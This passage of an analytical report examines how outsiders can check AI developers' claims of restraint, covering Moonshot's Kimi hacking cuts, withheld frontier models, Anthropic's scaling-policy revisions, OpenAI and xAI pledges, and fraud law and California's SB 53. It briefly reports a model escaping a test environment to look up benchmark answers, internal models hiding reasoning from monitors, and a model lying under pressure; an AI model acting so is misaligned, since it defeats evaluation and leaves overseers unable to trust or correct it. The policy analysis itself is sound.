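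The cuts had a real effect, since the released model failed twice as often as the version without them. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. According to Moonshot, much of the model's hacking ability came from better general coding data, which the company kept. A regulator who heard that the company had "reduced" the model's hacking skills might have expected K3.1 Pro to be less dangerous than K3, when it was far more capable.

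Moonshot had its own reasons to want people to believe it was cautious. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that, a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba and Tencent also scaled back their models' offensive skills. Moonshot must have removed the data before most of the training, so the published draft probably did not cause the decision, though the company may have expected the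 rules.

After the weights came out, outsiders could test part of the claim. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on cybersecurity tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and refused no questions on safety grounds. In Moonshot's own results, however, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, ahead of K3.1 Pro. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since only the outside test shows K3.1 Pro exceeding what other open models could do.

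Moonshot had made a narrower promise, not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The available scores suggest it kept that promise. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, while three closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 83 and 100, according to a table in ITHome's *Moonshot opens the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). But a company that runs a closed model can monitor and block its users, which Moonshot cannot do once people have downloaded its model. A slightly weaker open model may therefore be more useful to criminals than a stronger closed one. K3.1 Pro's size limits this somewhat. ITHome puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, which is far too much for an ordinary computer.

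Even with public weights, outsiders cannot check the most important comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can measure what the released model can do, but Moonshot has not published the version that scored 90.5 per cent. Outsiders therefore have only Moonshot's word that it made the cuts and that they lowered the score by 9.5 points.

### The models that stayed inside

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarised the report, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some sources said internal models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring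 them.

This time the claim came from employees, most of them anonymous, and their interests are harder to work out. Those who own shares could lose money if such a story frightened investors, which is a reason to take them seriously. Others wanted a halt, which gave them a reason to describe the danger vividly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time that day, in premarket trading, but gives no evidence that the article caused the fall.

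In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the models existed. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Company records could confirm the delay, but the rest of the replies concern what the companies may do later.

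Outsiders had seen some of the evidence before the article appeared. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and other work, and that was noticeably better than the company's other models at many internal tasks. In September, Axios reported OpenAI's announcement that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model later helped prove hundreds of other results, and a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of an unreleased Claude model.

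Proofs are good evidence that such models exist, because a proof is very hard to find and much easier to check. A company without a strong model could not have produced hundreds of them. Developers can also publish proofs without harming anyone, whereas publishing a new attack on Windows would be dangerous. But a proof shows only the minimum a model can do, and it doesn't show how much the mathematicians helped. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also give a regulator little evidence about whether the same model can break into a bank or whether its developer can control it.

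### Why a confirmed capability leaves the motive open

In all four cases outsiders confirmed some of what the developers or their employees had said, and the confirmed part was mostly about capability.

| Claim | What outsiders confirmed | What outsiders could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes well enough for people to misuse it | Its ability, once others rebuilt it and OpenAI published it | Whether the delay prevented harm |
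| Mythos Preview is a powerful hacker, so Anthropic will not sell it generally | Its ability against weakly defended targets, and its absence from general sale in November | How much the danger mattered in the decision |
| Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills | The skills that remain | The size of the cut |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models | Exceptional mathematical ability | Other abilities, and the reasons for holding the models back |

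A test that confirms a withheld model's capability is weak evidence about the developer's motive, because it rules out a bluff. Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to be withholding a model because of danger or for publicity. Suppose also that a company worried about danger would have a model as capable as it claims 90 per cent of the time, and a company seeking publicity, being more inclined to exaggerate, only 45 per cent of the time. If tests confirm the capability, the probability that danger is the motive rises from 50 to 67 per cent. But a company seeking publicity will not exaggerate if it knows that testers are coming, and the probability then stays at 50 per cent. Anthropic gave AISI early access, so it knew that its claims would be tested.

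Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, notes that AISI's task was to measure Mythos Preview's capabilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

Companies also keep models private for reasons other than restraint. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Outside pressure can also lead a company to limit access. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The Information described such releases as a "new normal" following the Trump administration's showdown with Anthropic. A customer without access to the model could not have told whether OpenAI was being cautious or responding to government pressure.

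How a period of restraint ends can reveal more about the developer's motive than any test of the model. If Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it lacked safeguards, it should have released similar models once it had them, and Fable 5 did come with a new safeguard against high-risk requests. That fits the company's explanation, but Anthropic could also have needed two months to find enough computing power and added the safeguard to avoid criticism. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right only by learning whether Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards or computing power, and that would be in its internal records.

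## Have developers kept their promises of restraint?

Outsiders can check a promise of restraint more easily than a motive, because they can compare its dated, public text with what the company did later. But they can compare it only with conduct the company discloses, and this limited the first comprehensive attempt to score AI companies' promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let internal and external testers attack their models, to protect unreleased weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

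*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The researchers searched only each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found no relevant documents.

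OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent, and the six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Scores in this category depended on whether a company described its security practices, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited which staff could reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

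The companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. If all 16 companies had kept the promise and only one in six had published evidence, the average would also have been about 17 per cent. The promise also suited some signatories poorly because they hardly develop models of their own. Scores could also be too high for a company that publishes a good description of a security programme it barely runs.

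The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it. They want these reports to show what each company changed, since it may already have been doing much of what it promised.

The study is useful mainly as background on claims of restraint, because none of the eight commitments required a company to stop training a model or to hold one back. Testing a model and writing a report require much less sacrifice than giving up a finished product, and a company that planned to break its larger promises later would still have reason to keep small ones like these. Evidence about promises that require more sacrifice has to come from individual cases, and Anthropic's is the best documented.

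### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. The policy linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

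The policy always contained an escape clause, and Anthropic later widened it. In the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This condition is much easier to meet, because one careless competitor is enough. Anthropic said it would then also invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

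A company can also loosen a promise to pause without touching the pause itself, by changing what triggers it or what satisfies it. Anthropic did some of both:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had missed the old deadline by three days, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
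- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that the company no longer had to protect model weights against its own most sophisticated insiders.

The last of these changes came in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The company argued that the dangers at this level did not depend on insiders stealing weights, and it may well be right. But when a developer relaxes a standard just as it falls due, no one finds out whether the developer would have paused to meet it.

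Anthropic did put the other ASL-3 safeguards in place because it could no longer make a good case that the danger was low, although it had no proof that the danger was high. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that, without something like the policy, he believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he says they did so because the goal was published. A commenter on his post doubts that the result matters much, estimating that a determined person can still get around any model's safeguards in about ten hours.

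### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as commitments. It turned the stricter protections it had foreseen for more capable models, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the industry.

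Anthropic promised two publications in place of the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, though the company says they are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them.

Anthropic's main argument in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up its promise before the circumstances that would have excused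 breaking it had occurred.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for making the change at that point. Its tests had proved ambiguous, because a model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge without giving strong evidence of danger. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the safeguards it had foreseen were also probably beyond any single company, and it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

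Some of this was new in 2026, but the collective-action problem was not. The 2023 escape clause already covered the case of reckless competitors. Karnofsky, who led the revision, says that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and that the lack of regulation was not new. The company's account emphasises changed circumstances, whereas Karnofsky puts more weight on a change in thinking, and says the revision mainly corrected flaws in the original design. He acknowledges that people tell different stories about what changed, and believes that both his account and the company's are honest.

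### The pressure not to find danger

Karnofsky's most useful evidence for a regulator is his account of how the promise to pause affected Anthropic internally. The company's leaders thought it reasonably probable that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without slowing down, potentially for years, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been very damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure himself. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the promise to pause increased b, the difference between the sender's and receiver's interests.

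On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a single, higher one. To its credit, Anthropic had volunteered a report on the model's sabotage risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same finding if it had no stake in the result.

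If Karnofsky is right, a regulator faces a trade-off between strict promises and honest reports. Version 3.0 should make Anthropic's reports more candid, because the company no longer has to stop if it admits danger. A regulator with the power to act on those reports might prefer this, but one that lacks that power and was relying on Anthropic to stop itself has lost more than it gained.

### People who relied on the promise

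Karnofsky admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. He says that a unilateral pause was never a main goal of such policies as he understood them. But he began working at Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, and his intentions in 2023 do not establish what the company's leaders intended.

The commenter on his post says that on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees told outsiders that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it to the thresholds. Employees reportedly dismissed the commenter's objection that no company could soon secure its weights against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Karnofsky now agrees that the requirement was out of reach without a long slowdown.

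If the account is accurate, it suggests overconfidence more than deceit. Employees who thought they could achieve the safeguards could sincerely promise to pause if the safeguards were not in place, because they did not expect to have to. They had probably never seriously considered what they would give up by pausing. But the account comes from one critic, and staff may believe a promise that their leaders do not.

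The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the charge more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can point out that the text always allowed revision. But the assurances were stronger than the text, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding.

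GovAI's verdict on version 3.0 is mixed. Its researchers first reacted badly, mainly because they thought the new version made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could admit that it would not pause. The researchers, who had already doubted that it ever would, thought this was the best option.

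They still complained that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also thought it could have made more promises that do not depend on what its rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. And they argued that if only regulation can solve a collective-action problem, the company should have been campaigning harder for it.

### What remains of the pause

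Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes tightened it by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and by requiring Anthropic to disclose each redaction. Another change loosened a promise to share unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Anthropic now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can therefore compare the full report with the public one.

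Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That is true of any company, so it adds nothing to the promise. More substantial are two conditional commitments in Anthropic's current text, both of which apply to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
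- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic considers a case between these two likely, in which the race is close and at least one rival is careless. It promises no delay in that case. The second commitment is a version of "we will slow down if you do", and it applies only if Anthropic is convinced about every relevant rival. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. Outsiders would have even less information, so they could hardly show that Anthropic was wrong to decide that neither condition held.

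### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and a group of prominent signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), at least 80 people had signed at the launch, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The number of signatories later passed 1,000.

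Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that signatories questioned the February revision of Anthropic's pause pledge, and that the Center for AI Safety accused the company of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. Anthropic certainly weakened the pledge, but it is harder to justify saying it did so "quietly", since it announced and explained the rewrite and listed its later changes. The word better fits the May 2025 narrowing of the security standard, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote.

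The signatories include Nobel laureates and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and they range from people who want AI to slow down to people who want it to speed up. But their names add less support than they seem to, because some signatories run or helped found other AI companies and could gain if investors or officials trusted Anthropic less. The charge about the pledge rests on published documents, so readers can check it without trusting the signatories.

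The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that there have been too few critics, and that Anthropic's leaders discourage researchers from speaking against the company by funding most of the AI safety field. If so, a regulator should not read much into researchers' silence.

Amodei had answered similar criticism shortly before, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin had given several reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the loss of the pause and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including the delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its clash with the US Department of War. He noted that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that these losses were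 substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic has sometimes accepted a loss for the sake of caution, but not that it would have paused, which would have meant a far larger loss than any on the list.

### OpenAI's computing pledge and xAI's honesty limit

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and said the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its research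 groups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's capacity later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 per cent of the total. The pledge also gave no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could in principle say until July 2027 that it still meant to deliver, although the team that was to receive the computing power no longer exists. The most likely explanation is that the promise became harder to keep. OpenAI made it when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and every chip given to the team was one the company could not use to serve customers or train its next model.

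xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise that was unusual in containing a number. In August 2025 it said in its safety framework that it would deploy models only if they lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. That month it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported rate of 71.9 per cent. The company's explanation was that people would use the model for coding and were unlikely to use it widely as a general assistant.

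That is a sensible reason to care less about the result. But an exemption that a company announces together with the breach looks the same as an excuse. Circumstances can hardly have changed much in a month, so either nobody at xAI treated the limit as binding, which would make the promise insincere, or nobody compared it with the result until the model was ready, which would make it careless. Outsiders know about the breach only because xAI set a precise limit and then published a figure that exceeded it.

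### A promise that came due

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow its work on its own because of a safety framework. Six months later OpenAI partly contradicted him by delaying Astra and pausing some of its training for two weeks.

How much OpenAI's two-week pause counts as restraint depends on whether it slowed development significantly and on how much of the company's work continued. The framework called for a halt to further development, but the pause covered only one stage of training. On the available evidence, OpenAI kept part of an expensive promise and began revising it at the same time.

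### Why the record seldom shows what went wrong

A promise can fail because the company never meant it, later revised it, or found that the benefits of breaking it had come to outweigh the reasons for keeping it. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case and the records that could disprove it.

| Promise | Likeliest reading | Records that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause without adequate safeguards | Revised, as keeping it came to look more expensive | Discussions in 2023 of whether the company would really pause |
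| OpenAI will give a fifth of its 2023 computing power to one team | Outgrown by demand for products | The allocation plans that OpenAI made in July 2023 |
| xAI will not deploy a model that lies half the time on MASK | Insincere or careless | Messages about the limit before the release |
| OpenAI will halt development at Critical | Kept in part, and under revision | Training logs for August and September 2026 |

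All of these records are inside the companies. Outsiders find it especially hard to tell whether a company loosened a policy because it reconsidered or because its incentives grew, since a company under commercial pressure will usually find arguments for a looser policy, and some will be good. Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the pause may be correct, but Anthropic would have had a motive to accept them even if they were not.

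The cases are also a poor sample of promises in general. Most promises to stop at a dangerous threshold have not yet been tested, so they count as neither kept nor broken. Anthropic changed its promise before reaching the threshold, so no one will ever know whether it would have paused. Kept promises attract less attention than broken ones, and a company that presents itself as careful attracts more critics than one that promises little.

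Breaches of precise promises are also easier to notice. Suppose one company makes ten precise promises, keeps nine and publishes enough for outsiders to notice the breach. Another makes ten vague promises and breaks five, but outsiders have only a one in ten chance of noticing each breach. On average, outsiders will know of one breach by the first company and half a breach by the second, although the second broke five times as many promises. A regulator that only counted known breaches would reward vagueness and secrecy. Anthropic told the public that its evaluations were three days late, which is more than most companies have disclosed about their own shortfalls.

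### The promises of autumn 2026

Developers made new promises in the autumn. In September Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman and Musk said they agreed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Amodei has since proposed laws to bring about a slowdown, and on 19 November he pledged to pace Anthropic's own work.

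*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Experts told the Associated Press, whose report the newspaper carried, that such talk could also help both companies with politicians and investors before they sold shares to the public. Altman then said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay would therefore cost OpenAI less than a company with no other way to raise money.

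The widest promise came on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
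- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". Like the commitments of 2023, it contains no promise to stop. The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when no mechanism existed for monitoring whether companies kept their promises. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could hire a friendly auditor, set it an easy task and truthfully say that it had complied.

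If the companies followed Wang and colleagues' advice, each would publish an account of its four layers by the end of March 2027, six months after signing. In it, the company would name the auditor, describe what the auditor saw and list the problems that the board committee had ordered it to fix. Outcomes could also provide some evidence, because the companies agreed to prevent their models from entering other systems in unintended ways. But reported break-ins might fall because models were behaving better or because companies were reporting fewer of them, so outsiders would also need to know how each company looks for break-ins.

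Amodei's pledge is harder to check. If Anthropic delays a valuable model while its rivals release theirs, and explains which evidence of safety is missing, that will be good evidence that he meant it. If the company never delays a model, all its models may have been safe enough, or it may have become confident too easily. Outsiders could tell which explanation was right only if Anthropic had written down in advance what evidence would give it confidence. Its safety roadmap does this for some of its work, but the first goals the company reported meeting, in April 2026, were to launch some research projects and to finish an internal report.

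The test for OpenAI is whether, before it sells shares, it can name the safety decisions it was not yet able to make in September and explain what has changed. If it goes public without doing so, outsiders will not know whether it waited for safety reasons or for a better price.

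## What does the law do about false statements and broken promises?

Courts can sometimes order a company to hand over internal records, such as emails and minutes, that would show why it acted as it did. But whoever sues needs a claim that the law recognises, and the law treats a false statement of fact differently from a broken promise.

Fraud ordinarily involves a false statement of fact. In most American states, a speaker commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement about something important to get someone to act on it, if that person reasonably relies on the statement and suffers a loss as a result. To prove that a developer lied about what its model could do, a plaintiff would need the company's test results and evidence that the people who spoke for it knew about them.

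Contract law normally governs broken promises, and it compensates the other party whether or not the promise was sincere. But a safety framework is rarely a contract. The developer publishes it for the public and nobody gives anything in return, so nobody in particular can sue when the developer breaks it.

### When a promise is fraud

Making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud, which lawyers call promissory fraud. An early example is the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors invited the public to lend it money, saying they would spend it on improving the company's buildings and expanding its trade, but they wanted it to pay off pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so the directors had misstated a fact.

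In *Insincere Promises* (2005), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass argue that courts should not assume that every promise implies the same intention to perform, since the context may show that the speaker meant less. For example, a company that writes "we may revise this policy" in its safety framework has not implied that it will keep the policy forever, though it may still have implied that it had no plan to drop it.

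A developer that meant its promise and changed its mind a week later has not committed fraud, however much harm the change does. The California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that a plaintiff needs more evidence than the breach itself, and listed circumstances from which courts have inferred that a speaker never meant to perform:

- The speaker was insolvent.
- The speaker repudiated the promise soon after making it.
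- The speaker never even tried to perform.
- The speaker went on giving assurances after it was clear that they would not perform.

xAI's limit on lying comes closest to this pattern, because the company deployed a model that exceeded the limit in the same month. With OpenAI's computing pledge, a court might ask whether the company ever tried to deliver the promised share. Anthropic's promise to pause would make a weak case, since the company kept the promise in its policy for more than two years and spent money on some of the safeguards that the policy required. Emails from 2023 in which executives agreed that they would never pause would change that. But a plaintiff alleging fraud usually has to give specific facts before a court will order a company to produce such emails, and without the emails the plaintiff may have no specific facts to give.

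The plaintiff must also have lost something by relying on the promise. An employee who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's policy might qualify. If legislators decided not to regulate because they believed a developer, they have no loss of their own to claim.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the US government in a matter it is responsible for, even if the statement is volunteered and not under oath. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this to a promise, upholding the conviction of a bidder for a government contract who had certified that he would not disclose his prices to competitors. So a developer that privately assures a federal agency of its restraint takes a larger legal risk than one that makes the same assurance in a blog post, though prosecutors would have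 to prove that it was lying when it gave the assurance.

### How SB 53 makes a promise checkable

The California Legislature's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Whenever they deploy a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

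The law also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is complying with its own framework. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

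Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release a model in its highest risk tier until outside testers have tried to break the safeguards. While no such model exists, the rule is only a promise. Once the developer releases one, the Attorney General can check whether the testing happened by comparing the framework with the company's records, without having to find out what anyone intended when the company wrote the rule. A company that made the rule sincerely but later failed to follow it has still broken the law.

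But the company can avoid a breach by changing the rule first. SB 53 allows a developer to modify its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification. It also seems to let a developer change a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule four weeks later. Anthropic's removal of its pause in February 2026 would be hard to challenge under this provision, because the company published the rewrite and its reasons together. SB 53 therefore does little to hold a company to a promise that has become burdensome. It does require the company to announce that it is giving up the promise, so a regulator knows when to stop relying on it.

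The ban on false statements covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, so a company that invented a catastrophic danger to advertise its model would break the law just as one that hid a danger would. A company's false claim that it has no stronger model internally would probably break the law only if it misled people about catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk.

Developers have an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that tests its model thoroughly but honestly underestimates its danger should be protected, while one that sincerely believes its model is harmless without having tested it is not. The exception covers only the ban on false statements, and nothing in that part of the law excuses a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake.

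Legislators weakened the bill considerably before they passed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's final week, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used internally. The law prescribes no particular standards, so the state will judge each company by rules the company wrote itself.

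### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public test of California's AI safety law came within weeks of it taking effect in January 2026. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

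OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

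The two sides first disagreed about what the rule meant, which any reader of the framework can judge. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it. It is uncertain whether they would do the same with safety frameworks, but doing so would give companies a reason to write clearly. Otherwise, a company could write a loose rule and choose the more lenient meaning when it has a product ready.

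The other disagreement, about whether the model had long-range autonomy, reflects the familiar difficulty of showing that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI was wrong about the model, it could argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

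In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet regulatory obligations. It is probably meant for more than one regulator, since its headings include "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI Act. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes its central commitment, which is to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), assign it a tier from one to three in each, and apply safeguards to match.

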